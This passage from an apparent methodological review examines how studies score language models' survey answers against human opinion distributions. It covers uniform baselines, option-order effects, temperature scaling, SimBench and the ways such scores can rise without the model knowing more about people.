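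The exceptions matter for current models, which have had far more training than GPT-2 or the first Llama models. If raw alignment scores in larger tuned models no longer track how evenly a group's answers are spread, the entropy of those answers will be a poor predictor of where the group ranks in alignment with the model.

### A confident model can reverse the ranking

A model that puts all its probability on one option also ranks groups partly by how united they are, but often in the opposite direction. If it chooses option c, its Wasserstein distance from a group is the average distance between people's answers and that option:

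W = Σ pᵢ |i − c|

Suppose two groups both favour the second of four options, but one is more united:

| Group's shares (%) | Similarity to a uniform answer | Similarity to an answer all on the second option |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 45, 30, 10 | 0.883 | 0.783 |
| 10, 70, 15, 5 | 0.783 | 0.883 |

The uniform answer is closer to the divided group and the confident answer is closer to the united one, although both groups have the same favourite option. If training makes a model more confident, the group it matches best can change even if the model has no new leaning towards either group. The united group gains only if the model picks an option near that group's favourite. If the model put all its probability on the fourth option, the united group would score 0.383 and the divided one 0.450.

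This could account for part of the shift towards wealthy people. Low-income respondents gave the most even answers of any income group, which would raise their score with a near-uniform model and could lower it with a confident one. The shift is also small and uneven. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 for the lowest income group and 0.708 for the highest. Text-davinci-001 still scored slightly higher for the lowest group, at 0.716 against 0.710. So did text-ada-001, a small tuned model that also matched conservatives better than liberals.

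*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer controversial questions as a member of various groups, then used statistical tests to check whether its answers could have come from the same distribution as each group's. The tests rejected a match on a large majority of questions for every group. Rejections became more common as people's answers became more even, and the model failed for nearly all groups on the most evenly divided questions, where a near-uniform model would be expected to do best.

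### One random order per question

Santurkar and colleagues checked whether the order of the options affected their results. They drew one random order for each question, used it for all nine models, and repeated the analysis. The overall score in this repeat was 0.814 for ada and 0.682 for text-davinci-003. They report that scores dropped slightly for all models but the main trends did not change, including the ranking of models and the groups the models matched best.

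This check doesn't average out position bias, because each model still sees each question in only one order. A model that always chooses the option labeled A now gives a random answer to each question, but it still puts all its weight on that one answer.

Such a model would rank groups consistently without using the content of the options. Over many questions, it would average 0.625 for the divided group in the table above and 0.642 for the united one, because more of the united group's answers are in the middle of the scale. Another set of random orders would give nearly the same ranking. A stable ranking is therefore not evidence that a model responds to the content of the options.

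The published scores also changed more than the researchers' summary suggests. When the options were in random order instead of the survey's order, text-davinci-002's score for moderates fell from 0.763 to 0.713, while davinci's rose from 0.792 to 0.800. The four base models and AI21's tuned model had scores for this group within 0.030 of one another in the survey's order but within 0.015 in random order, so about half of the spread between these models came from the order of the options.

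The party that some models matched better also changed. The table shows each model's score for Democrats minus its score for Republicans, so a positive number means the model was closer to Democrats.

| Model | Survey's order | One random order |
|---|---|---|
| ada (base) | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| davinci (base) | +0.012 | −0.003 |
| j1-grande (base) | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| j1-jumbo (base) | +0.009 | −0.004 |
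| j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | +0.019 | −0.011 |
| text-ada-001 (tuned) | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | +0.011 | +0.034 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | +0.020 | +0.044 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | +0.039 | +0.047 |

Davinci, j1-jumbo and j1-grande-v2-beta were closer to Democrats when the answers were in the survey's order and closer to Republicans when the order was random. The tables give no margins of error, so gaps of a few thousandths may mean nothing. But the change of 0.030 in j1-grande-v2-beta is larger than most of the gaps between groups that the paper interprets.

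The ranking of religious groups was even less stable. With the answer options in the survey's order, Hindus had the lowest score of the 12 religious groups for text-davinci-002, at 0.728. In random order, they tied with agnostics for the highest, at 0.722. The conclusion that OpenAI's tuned models match Hindus, Muslims and Buddhists less well than other religious groups therefore depends heavily on the order of the options.

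### The liberal lean of text-davinci-003

The three text-davinci models were closer to Democrats whether the answers appeared in the survey's order or a random order, and this lean was larger in the random order. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative people in the survey's order, and 0.708 and 0.639 in the random order. The survey's order is therefore unlikely to have created this lean. The lean towards educated people also remained, with scores of 0.703 for postgraduates and 0.664 for people who hadn't finished high school.

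Near-uniform answers can't explain these results, because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option. Agreement within groups still could, since a confident model's answers are closer to those of groups whose members mostly choose the same option as the model. Another test by Santurkar and colleagues helps to rule this out. They replaced each group's answers on contentious topics with its *modal view*, a distribution that puts almost all the probability on the group's most popular option. The groups' distributions are then equally concentrated and differ only in which option they favour. Text-davinci-003's answers were close to the modal views of liberals and moderates.

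The liberal lean is therefore the best supported of the paper's findings about groups. However, the model leans towards the most common liberal answer and does not reflect the range of opinion among liberals. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, which leaves out the disagreement among his own supporters. The lean also varied by topic, and on religion both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to conservatives.

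### Western countries and prompts that name a country

Durmus and colleagues' country ranking is harder to judge. In their re-analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found higher similarity for countries whose answers were more evenly divided, but they used Llama models and didn't name the most evenly divided countries. If Western publics are more evenly divided on these questions, this effect could produce some of the apparent Western bias.

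The Anthropic model's answers were far from uniform on at least some questions. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent. The economy was the choice of 41.2 per cent of Americans, 48.67 per cent of Turks and 83.08 per cent of Russians. A model that split its answers evenly would be closest to Turkey, but this one strongly preferred democracy, so it was closest to the United States. One question can't establish the cause of a ranking based on thousands, but it shows that the content of the questions sometimes affected the model's answers.

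Prompts that name a country provide better evidence. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from a particular country would answer, the model's answers generally became most similar to those of people in that country. The human answers were the same for every prompt, so only changes in the model's answers could have changed which country was most similar. A change in how evenly the model spreads probability across the options can reorder countries, but it is unlikely to keep putting the named country first.

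A model's answers can move closer to a population's and still be far off. When asked to answer as someone from Russia about sex between unmarried adults, the model assigned 73.9 per cent to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5 per cent to "morally acceptable". Among Russians, about 31 per cent chose "morally unacceptable" and 42.1 per cent "morally acceptable". Asking questions in Russian without naming the country left the model's answers closer to those from the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those from Russia.

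### Rankings from 2026

Researchers still rank groups and countries by their similarity to models. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people who took the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The models were closer to people who were richer, more educated and from more Western parts of Europe.

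Wightman and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times, took its most common answer, and measured how far each respondent's answer was from it on the scale. Averaging these scores over a group is like scoring a model that puts all its weight on one option, so a group whose answers cluster near that option scores higher than a divided group with the same most common answer. If educated Europeans agree with one another more than other respondents do, that alone could raise their score. The researchers weighted respondents to test whether countries differed only because of their social make-up, but the weighting doesn't make the spread of answers the same in each country.

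Using only a model's most common answer to each question also hides how much its answers vary. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 76.9 per cent of questions, compared with 15.1 per cent for DeepSeek V4. Further analyses that accounted for this variation gave similar results. However, the scale always ran in the survey's original direction, so repeating the questions couldn't reveal a bias towards one end.

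Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied 12 Asian countries and territories using Pew surveys, token probabilities and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They found that models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but not on religion, especially for religious minorities. Evenly spread answers could also explain this contrast. If members of a religious community largely agree about their faith, a model with such answers will score worse on those questions than on social issues that divide people, even if it understands both equally well.

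Shankar and colleagues also tested the models for stereotypes without relying on survey scores. The models rated negative descriptions of religious communities, such as Sunni and Shia Muslims, as more plausible than positive ones, which the evenness of a community's survey answers can't explain.

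## Do language models beat a uniform answer?

A similarity score is evidence that a model knows about a population only if it is better than the score of a uniform answer to the same questions. In comparisons by several research teams, the best models clearly beat the uniform answer when asked for percentages, but often lose to it when researchers read their token probabilities instead.

### One model, three ways of asking

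Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested five instruction-tuned models on three sets of questions. Two sets contain 100 contested questions each, from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. For the third, 346 people said how likely they were to read books from a New York Times list. The models answered as a named group, such as Republicans or the people of one country. One version of the prompt only named the group, and another also gave the group's real answers to the five most similar questions.

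The researchers collected answer distributions in three ways: reading the token probabilities, asking for a string of 30 letters as if 30 members of the group had answered, and asking for a verbalised distribution. They also tried correcting the token probabilities by temperature scaling, which makes a distribution flatter or sharper. The table gives the mean total variation distance from people's answers (lower is better). A uniform answer has a distance of 0.363.

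| Model | Token probabilities | After temperature scaling | 30 letters | Verbalised distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic's Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Every model scored worse than the uniform answer when measured by token probabilities, but better when it wrote out its answer. GPT-4 had the worst score by token probabilities and almost the best for written answers. On a scale where the uniform answer gets 0 and a perfect match gets 100, its score rose from about −52 to 37.

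The token probabilities did badly partly because they were concentrated on one or two options. Meister and colleagues showed the problem with a simpler task. They told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds. Written percentages and strings of 30 flips came much closer. The task favours written percentages, because the model only has to copy a number, but it shows that a model's token probabilities can be wrong even when the prompt states the correct odds.

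Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature τ above 1 flattens the distribution without changing the ranking of the options. Suppose 15, 45, 30 and 10 per cent of people chose the four options of the example question, and a model gives those options 1, 96, 2 and 1 per cent. With τ = 4, the model's shares become 16, 50, 19 and 16 per cent, and their total variation distance from the human shares falls from 0.51 to 0.11.

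GPT-4's distance fell by half in this way, to well below that of the uniform answer. Its token probabilities therefore contained information about which options people prefer, but the model's overconfidence had hidden it. The 0.273 is a best case, though, because the researchers chose the temperature that brought the model closest to the true human answers. They chose only one temperature for each set of questions and type of prompt, which limits how much this choice could reduce the distance.

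Llama 3 stayed at 0.469, but a full search over temperatures should never end above 0.363. This is because a very high temperature makes any distribution almost uniform. Either the search covered a limited range of temperatures or some letters had no recorded probability, which changing the temperature can't fix.

The result also depends on the choice of questions. On GlobalOpinionQA, GPT-4's token probabilities were about as far from people's answers as the uniform answer was, at 0.484 against 0.486. Meister and colleagues had picked questions on which countries differ most, and people within a country often agree on these. In Pakistan, for example, 95 per cent call drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, so a uniform answer to that four-option question is off by 0.70. On the other two sets, the uniform answer's distance works out at about 0.30, and GPT-4's token probabilities were almost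 twice as far away.

Crowdworkers who guessed the answers for those two sets had a distance of 0.250, which was better than the uniform answer but worse than the 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalised answers. Meister and colleagues don't consider GPT-4's better score a great success, because people are known to misjudge the views of the opposing party.

The right measure depends on what the model is for. If a researcher wants simulated respondents who answer one at a time, overconfident token probabilities are a fault, because nearly all the respondents would give the same answer. If the researcher wants to know what a model can report about a group, the verbalised distribution is the better measure. A string of 30 letters falls between these two measures, but the sample is so small that even 30 draws from the true human distribution would have a distance of 0.115 from it.

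### SimBench and its zero point

SimBench, which introduced the baseline-adjusted score, is the largest comparison of language models with a uniform answer. Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets and tested 45 models. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 test cases about broad populations, and another has 6,343 about groups defined by a trait such as age or religion.

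The simple form of the score divides by the uniform answer's distance on each question, which fails when people are almost evenly split. If 26, 24, 25 and 25 per cent choose four options, the uniform answer is off by only 0.01, and a model that is off by 0.05 would score −400. If people are exactly evenly split, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform answer's average distance over the whole dataset:

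score on question i = 100 × (1 − TV(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) / average TV(P, U))

With this change, a uniform answer gets 0 on average over a dataset but not on each question. Take a dataset with two questions, the example question and one on which 94 per cent of people choose the same option and 2 per cent choose each of the other three. The uniform answer's distances are 0.25 and 0.69, which average 0.47, so it scores 47 on the first question and −47 on the second. A model that answers uniformly will look good on questions that divide people and bad on questions where they agree.

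Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80. Its mean total variation distance was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform answer. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.52. Most of the models (34 of 45) scored below 20. Ten models, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer, scored below 0, and seven of them were instruction-tuned. Larger models generally did better, but more reasoning before answering hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it reasoned first.

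The best model's score of 40.80 compares how far its answers are from people's with how far a uniform answer is from people's. Hu and colleagues interpret the score to mean that the model's answers are still closer to a uniform answer than to people's, but it doesn't measure how far the model is from uniform. A model can score 40 with answers that are far from both.

Scores also vary widely by topic. The best models reached about 60 on OpinionQA, but even they often did worse than the uniform answer on questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and how funny a joke is. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the average of 40.80 is not an estimate of what the best models of late 2026 would score.

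### Do base models keep the range of opinion?

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, grouping the questions by the normalised entropy of people's answers. On questions where people largely agreed, the tuned versions scored up to 40 points higher. Their lead shrank steadily as people became more divided, and above an entropy of about 0.8 they scored lower than the base models. On a two-option question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76:24. The example question has an entropy of 0.89, which puts it in the range where the tuned versions scored lower.

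The correlation between the entropy of people's answers and the gain from tuning was −0.942 for averages over groups of questions. Single questions vary much more.

The researchers' explanation is that base models keep the diversity of human opinion and that tuning removes it. Pre-training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training text to the model. This divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people write. Training on human feedback minimises a divergence in the other direction, from the model to a target that favours highly rated replies, so the model can put most of its probability on one highly rated reply.

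A simpler explanation is that base models spread their answers widely whatever the topic, as they did in the census study, and that a wide spread happens to match the responses to questions on which people are divided.

The two explanations differ on questions where people agree. A model that had kept the range of opinion would give concentrated answers to these questions, and there would be no obvious reason for it to do worse on them. But the base models did worse on them. In a regression that allowed for differences between datasets and models, their total variation distance from people's answers fell by about 0.25 as the entropy of those answers rose from 0 to 1. The distance for a uniform answer falls more over that range, from 0.75 to 0 on a four-option question.

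However, the best base models, from the OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, did beat a uniform answer, scoring between about 12 and 16. No answer can beat the uniform one when people are evenly split, so these points must come from questions on which people lean one way. A model would score 16 if its answers blended 16 per cent of the true human distribution with 84 per cent of a uniform one. Such answers would partly reflect people's preferences, but most of their spread would be unrelated to them. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored only 1.21, barely better than a uniform answer.

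The crossover is therefore weak evidence that base models represent disagreement among people. The evidence would be stronger if a base model beat the uniform answer by a clear margin, both on questions where people agree and on questions where they only moderately favor one answer, and if the spread of its answers narrowed and widened with the spread of people's answers.

Hu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of tuning with a statistical analysis. They estimate that tuning lowers scores by 1.74 points by making answers less spread out and raises them by 6.46 points in other ways, which they attribute to better instruction-following. But they used token probabilities for the base models and asked the tuned models to state their answer distributions as percentages. The 6.46 points therefore include any benefit of asking for percentages. That benefit is large, because many scores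 fell far below 0 when they used token probabilities for tuned models instead.

### Separating training from the way of asking

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested base and tuned models in both ways, which makes it possible to tell the two effects apart. They used 59 four-option questions about economics from a 2019 Pew poll and asked about the whole population and six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. In the task they call "emulation", the model replies in free text as a single respondent, and in "estimation" it is asked to write out a distribution of answers. The uniform answer had a mean total variation distance of 0.271.

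| Model family | Base, emulation | Tuned, emulation | Base, estimation | Tuned, estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The tuned models did far worse than the uniform answer at emulation because their replies were too similar. Making their output more random didn't fix this. At estimation, two of the three clearly beat the uniform answer.

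SimBench's comparison roughly corresponds to the first and last columns, although it used token probabilities rather than free text for base models. For Olmo 3 32B, the distance falls by 0.089 between those columns. Asking the base model to estimate instead of emulate accounts for 0.051 of that, and tuning accounts for the remaining 0.038. Asking for an estimate also accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement in Qwen3 14B. Neither change helped the 7-billion-parameter model. Much of the apparent benefit of tuning in SimBench may therefore come from asking for percentages.

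These results also bear on whether base models preserve the range of human opinion. The models never saw the options in the emulation task, so neither confusion about letters nor position bias can explain the spread of their answers. Their answers were still about as far from people's answers as the uniform answer was, and were closer in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They did reflect some group differences, since the differences between the models' answers for different groups correlated with the real differences at 0.61 to 0.75.

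The base models beat the uniform answer in 20 of 21 comparisons when scored by Wasserstein distance. Grief-Albert and colleagues take this to mean that the models' answers fall near the right options even when the exact shares are wrong. But this measure favours the middle of the scale, which makes the uniform answer easier to beat, so a base model could win many of these comparisons by avoiding extreme answers.

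Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, had the strongest result in the study. Its total variation distance at estimation was 0.142, a baseline-adjusted score of about 48. Its Wasserstein distance was 0.267 steps, compared with 0.582 for the uniform answer. A margin this large is hard to explain by a good choice of spread alone.

### What beating the uniform answer leaves open

A uniform answer scores zero on this scale, but a positive score doesn't mean that a model gets the majority opinion right. The mirror-image answer to the example question scores +20 even though it reverses the majority.

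Hu and colleagues also report how closely the models' ranking of the options matches people's, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the opposite order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.673. This measure doesn't reliably detect a reversal either. The mirror-image answer has a rank correlation of 0.6 with people's answers, because both rank the two middle options above the two end options.

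The use of the uniform answer as the zero point is also open to dispute. Hu and colleagues chose it because it requires no knowledge of the population and works for any number of options. They argue that a baseline using the most popular answer would already contain some knowledge. That is a good reason to use the uniform answer as a common standard across 20 datasets, but it also makes the standard easy to beat. A model can do better than uniform by learning general habits of survey respondents, such as avoiding the ends of a scale, without knowing anything about the question.

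Some researchers use a harder baseline taken from human data. For example, *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of simulated consumers, compares models with three baselines on whether people buy a product, which brand they choose and how much they buy. The best models beat all three baselines only on brand choice. On quantity, no model beat the overall distribution of people's answers, even though the models had details of each situation that this baseline ignored.

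Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested predictions about individuals against an even more informed baseline. They gave four models a real respondent's age, sex, education and other traits, and asked how that person had answered. The questions came from the US General Social Survey and from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The main baseline was a lookup table of how people with the same traits had answered, built from respondents not in the test.

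No language model beat the table. On the American questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied with it at 58.9 per cent correct, while a simple statistical model reached 62.2 per cent. On the World Values Survey, the table scored 38.8 per cent and Sonnet 27.7 per cent.

The comparison with a uniform answer is more favourable to the models. Chen and colleagues also asked for percentages and scored them with the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted shares and the person's actual answer, so lower is better. A uniform answer to a question with k options always scores 1 − 1/k. The first row of the table shows the unweighted average of this score over the questions.

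| Prediction | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform answer | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Lookup table | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Sonnet closed about four fifths of the gap between the uniform answer and the lookup table on the American questions, and about a third on the World Values Survey. The models clearly contain some information about how people answer, but much less about people outside the United States. The table has an unfair advantage because it requires real answers to the question the model is supposed to predict, and a researcher who has those answers has less need of a model.

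The way of asking also mattered here. For whole populations, Sonnet's Jensen–Shannon divergence on the World Values Survey was 0.274 when it gave single answers and 0.037 when it gave percentages. Even a uniform answer to the example question has a divergence of only 0.056, so 0.037 is less impressive than it sounds.

The study also found two faults that such a low divergence can hide. Reversing the order of the options changed 9.8 per cent of Sonnet's single answers on the American questions and 14.3 per cent on the World Values Survey, while repeating the same American prompts changed only 1.1 per cent. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. A uniform answer has the opposite fault, because it is the same for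 every group.

### GPT-5's score of 0.86

Many studies still report similarity without a uniform baseline. For example, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked GPT-5 and other models to write out answer distributions for 144 World Values Survey questions and compared these with the answers in 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average score on OpinionQA's metric, 0.8621.

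GPT-5's score could be a large improvement on a uniform answer or almost none. A uniform answer scores 0.883 on the example question. On the 59 economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, its distance of 0.582 steps corresponds to a similarity of 0.806. It would do much worse on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. If a uniform answer scored 0.80 on the 144 questions, GPT-5's error would be 31 per cent smaller, but only 8 per cent smaller if the uniform answer scored 0.85.

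Small models' scores give some idea of how much of the scale is in use. A version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters scored 0.719 for China and 0.736 for Germany, while GPT-5 scored 0.835 and 0.883. The small model thus gets more than four fifths of GPT-5's score for both countries, and a difference of a few hundredths can be a substantial part of the range between weak and strong models.

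The highest achievable score is also unclear. In the main test, Liu and colleagues did not tell the models which country to answer for, so each model gave one distribution per question for all 66 populations. No single distribution can match them all, so the highest possible average is below 1. The paper does include a helpful baseline, the average of all the countries' answers, which matched most countries better than each model did, including DeepSeek-R1. This baseline is hard to beat because it comes from the same survey answers that the models had to match. If the table included both this average and a uniform answer, readers could see how far GPT-5 had improved on the uniform answer towards the best score that one answer for all countries can get.

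## How can a score rise without better knowledge of the population?

A similarity score can rise because a model has learned more about people, but simpler changes can also raise it. A developer can spread the model's answers more evenly or give every question the same stock answer, and a researcher can try several prompts and keep the one that scores best. Some of these methods have raised scores in published experiments. For others, the gain follows from how the metrics work.

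### Flattening the answers

The simplest method is to mix a model's answers with a uniform one. The confident answer to the example question puts everything on the second option, which 45 per cent of people chose. Keeping 40 per cent of that answer and spreading the other 60 per cent evenly gives

0.4 × (0, 100, 0, 0) + 0.6 × (25, 25, 25, 25) = (15, 55, 15, 15)

The cumulative shares are now 0.15, 0.70 and 0.85, against 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90 for the people, so

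W = 0 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, a similarity of 0.950

The total variation distance is also 0.15, so the baseline-adjusted score is 100 × (1 − 0.15/0.25) = +40. Before the change, the two scores were 0.783 and −120.

The model still has the same favourite, and it still can't say which of the other three options is more popular. It knows nothing more about people than before. A model that wrongly puts everything on the third option gains just as much Wasserstein similarity from the same step:

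| Answer | Shares (%) | Wasserstein similarity | Jensen–Shannon similarity | Baseline-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right favourite, confident | 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0.783 | 0.407 | −120 |
| Right favourite, flattened | 15, 55, 15, 15 | 0.950 | 0.840 | +40 |
| Wrong favourite, confident | 0, 0, 100, 0 | 0.717 | 0.298 | −180 |
| Wrong favourite, flattened | 15, 15, 55, 15 | 0.883 | 0.705 | −20 |

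On every measure, the flattened wrong answer beats the confident right one.

Flattening helps any model that scores below a uniform answer. If λ is the share of the uniform answer U in the mixture, convexity gives

D(P, (1 − λ)Q + λU) ≤ (1 − λ) D(P, Q) + λ D(P, U)

When U is closer than the model's answer Q to the distribution of people's answers P, the right-hand side is smaller than D(P, Q) for every λ above 0, so even slight flattening improves the score. The same is true of averages over a whole survey if the metric is total variation distance, Wasserstein distance or Jensen–Shannon divergence.

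Raising the temperature has a similar effect. In tests by Meister and colleagues, it halved the distance between GPT-4's answers and people's. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tried it on OpinionQA with the instruction-tuned, 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Using a single temperature for all questions cut the mean Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.17. The model's ranking of the options stayed the same, so the whole gain came from changing how spread out its answers were.

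Jo also chose a separate temperature for each question, using people's answers to that question, which lowered the distance to 0.11. By comparison, training the model on 70 per cent of the questions lowered it to 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. Jo points out that nobody could choose temperatures this way for a new survey. Still, adjusting the spread of the answers removed half of the distance without changing the model's most likely answer to any question.

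### The same answer shape for every scale

A model can also give the same stock answer to every question with the same number of options. For four options, one such answer is 14, 36, 36 and 14 per cent, which favours the middle options. On the example question, this answer has a Wasserstein similarity of 0.950 and a baseline-adjusted score of +60, although it doesn't depend on the question's content. Where 70, 20, 8 and 2 per cent of people choose the four options, the stock answer and a uniform answer both have a Wasserstein similarity of 0.64.

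How much a bell-shaped guess gains on real surveys depends on how often people avoid the end options, and Łajewska and colleagues found a gain when they tested one. A developer could probably find a better shape by averaging published results to learn what share of people usually picks the first of four options, the second, and so on. The developer would then know more about how questionnaires work, but this wouldn't help tell one opinion from another.

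### Keeping the best of several prompts

Santurkar and colleagues use a measure they call *steerability* to test whether a model can answer as a named group. They describe the group to the model in three ways, score all three prompts on each question, and keep the highest:

steerability = average over questions of max(score of prompt 1, score of prompt 2, score of prompt 3)

The best prompt can differ from question to question, and people's answers decide which one counts. This raises the score even if the prompts do nothing but add noise. Suppose a model responds to each prompt by putting all its probability on one of four options at random. On the example question, the four possible answers have Wasserstein similarities of 0.550, 0.783, 0.717 and 0.450, an average of 0.625. The best of three random answers averages

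(37 × 0.783 + 19 × 0.717 + 7 × 0.550 + 1 × 0.450)/64 = 0.733

The weights come from the 64 equally likely combinations of three draws. In 37 of them, for example, at least one prompt produces the second option. Using three draws instead of one raises the model's score by 0.108.

Santurkar and colleagues compare steerability with a default score that comes from one prompt, so the comparison favours steering. This strengthens their conclusion that steering helps only modestly and leaves the differences between groups in place. A report of a large benefit from steering on this measure would be harder to believe.

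Whether a model beats a uniform answer can depend on which prompt a researcher reports. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 three kinds of group description and scored each separately. Its mean Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.138 when the prompt stated the group as the answer to an earlier question, 0.143 with a first-person description, and 0.209 with an instruction to answer as a member. A uniform answer had a distance of 0.178, so the model did better than uniform with the first two prompts and worse with the third.

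The way of generating answers matters too, as Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found with 143 World Values Survey questions. He compared average answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and took the mean squared difference between model and population. For one Mistral model and the US population, the results were:

| How the model answered | Most likely text | Sampled texts |
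|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning first, then a score | 0.188 | 0.022 |

By the same measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. In one setting, the model is about as close to Americans as people in other Western countries are, and in another it is much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians. Flattening may again explain part of the difference between settings, because an average over many samples is less extreme than a single answer.

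The setting with the closest match also had a fault that doesn't show in the averages. Libovický measured which answers go together, such as whether someone who gives religion a large role in society also has traditional views of motherhood. On this measure, the Mistral model was farther from Americans (1.62) than countries were from each other (0.64 to 0.95).

A researcher can avoid the selection problem by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

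### Choosing the questions and their order

Choosing the order of the options can raise the score of a model with an order bias, and choosing the questions can raise the score even of a model without one. Łajewska and colleagues measured the total variation distance between a uniform answer and people's answers on several surveys. It was 0.254 on their questions from the US General Social Survey and 0.408 on a Pew survey about family and relationships. If the score is one minus this distance, a uniform answer gets 0.746 on the first survey and 0.592 on the second, so replacing the family questions with the General Social Survey questions would raise its score by 0.154 without any change to the model. A baseline-adjusted score removes this gain, because a uniform answer gets 0 on both surveys.

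### Reciting published results

Pew and the World Values Survey publish their results, so a model's training text may include them. Because the score measures how closely a model's answers match the published percentages, a model that reproduced those percentages from memory would score perfectly on those questions but might be no better at predicting answers to new ones.

Huang, Li and Shao (2025) report related evidence in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They drew small samples of real respondents from five surveys, trained models on them, and scored the models against the full surveys on the same questions. They also scored the samples themselves, without a model. The samples' average Wasserstein distance from the full surveys was 0.135. Three models trained directly on the samples' answer distributions scored 0.119, 0.121 and 0.139, and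 the same models scored 0.81 to 0.95 without training.

Handing back the sample worked about as well as the trained models, so the models' scores alone don't show that training taught them a great deal about the population. Huang and colleagues did better, reaching between 0.103 and 0.113, by training models on how answers shift between backgrounds, such as rural and urban. A model can therefore add something to the sample, but handing back the sample alone achieved most of the improvement over an untrained model.

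### What does training on surveys teach a model?

Training on survey results is harder to judge than the other methods because it can teach a model both a better shape for its answer distribution and real facts about people. Suh and colleagues built the SubPOP dataset for this purpose. Its training set has 3,229 questions from Pew surveys that OpinionQA doesn't include, with the answers of 22 US groups. They trained four base models to minimise the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), where P is the group's answer distribution and Q is the model's.

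On the example question, a model that puts 97 per cent on the second option and 1 per cent on each of the others has a loss of 1.89 bits, compared with 0.22 for a uniform answer and 0.11 for the flattened answer above. An overconfident model can therefore get most of the possible improvement by spreading its probability more evenly across the options.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on 500 contentious OpinionQA questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives mean Wasserstein distances. For the last row, they compared the original human sample with a resample of it to show how much error comes from sampling alone.

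| Answers | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Untrained models, three prompts | 0.138 to 0.209 | 0.160 to 0.247 |
| Models trained on SubPOP | 0.094 to 0.106 | 0.096 to 0.121 |
| Resampled humans | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The printed formula gives distances in steps, but these values look like fractions of the scale's length, as in OpinionQA's metric. The uniform answer's 0.178 would be low for a distance in steps, since Łajewska and colleagues found a uniform answer to be 0.61 to 0.77 steps from people's answers on three of the same Pew surveys. If the values are fractions, the OpinionQA similarity is 0.822 for a uniform answer, about 0.90 for the trained models and 0.969 for resampled humans. Jo's flattened model, at a distance of 0.17, may then have been little better than uniform, although Jo used more questions and compared the model with the whole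 population.

The trained models closed about half of the gap between the uniform answer and resampled humans on OpinionQA. A fixed bell shape can't account for that, because its distance was only 4 to 10 per cent below the uniform answer's on those three Pew surveys, compared with 40 to 47 per cent below for models trained on SubPOP.

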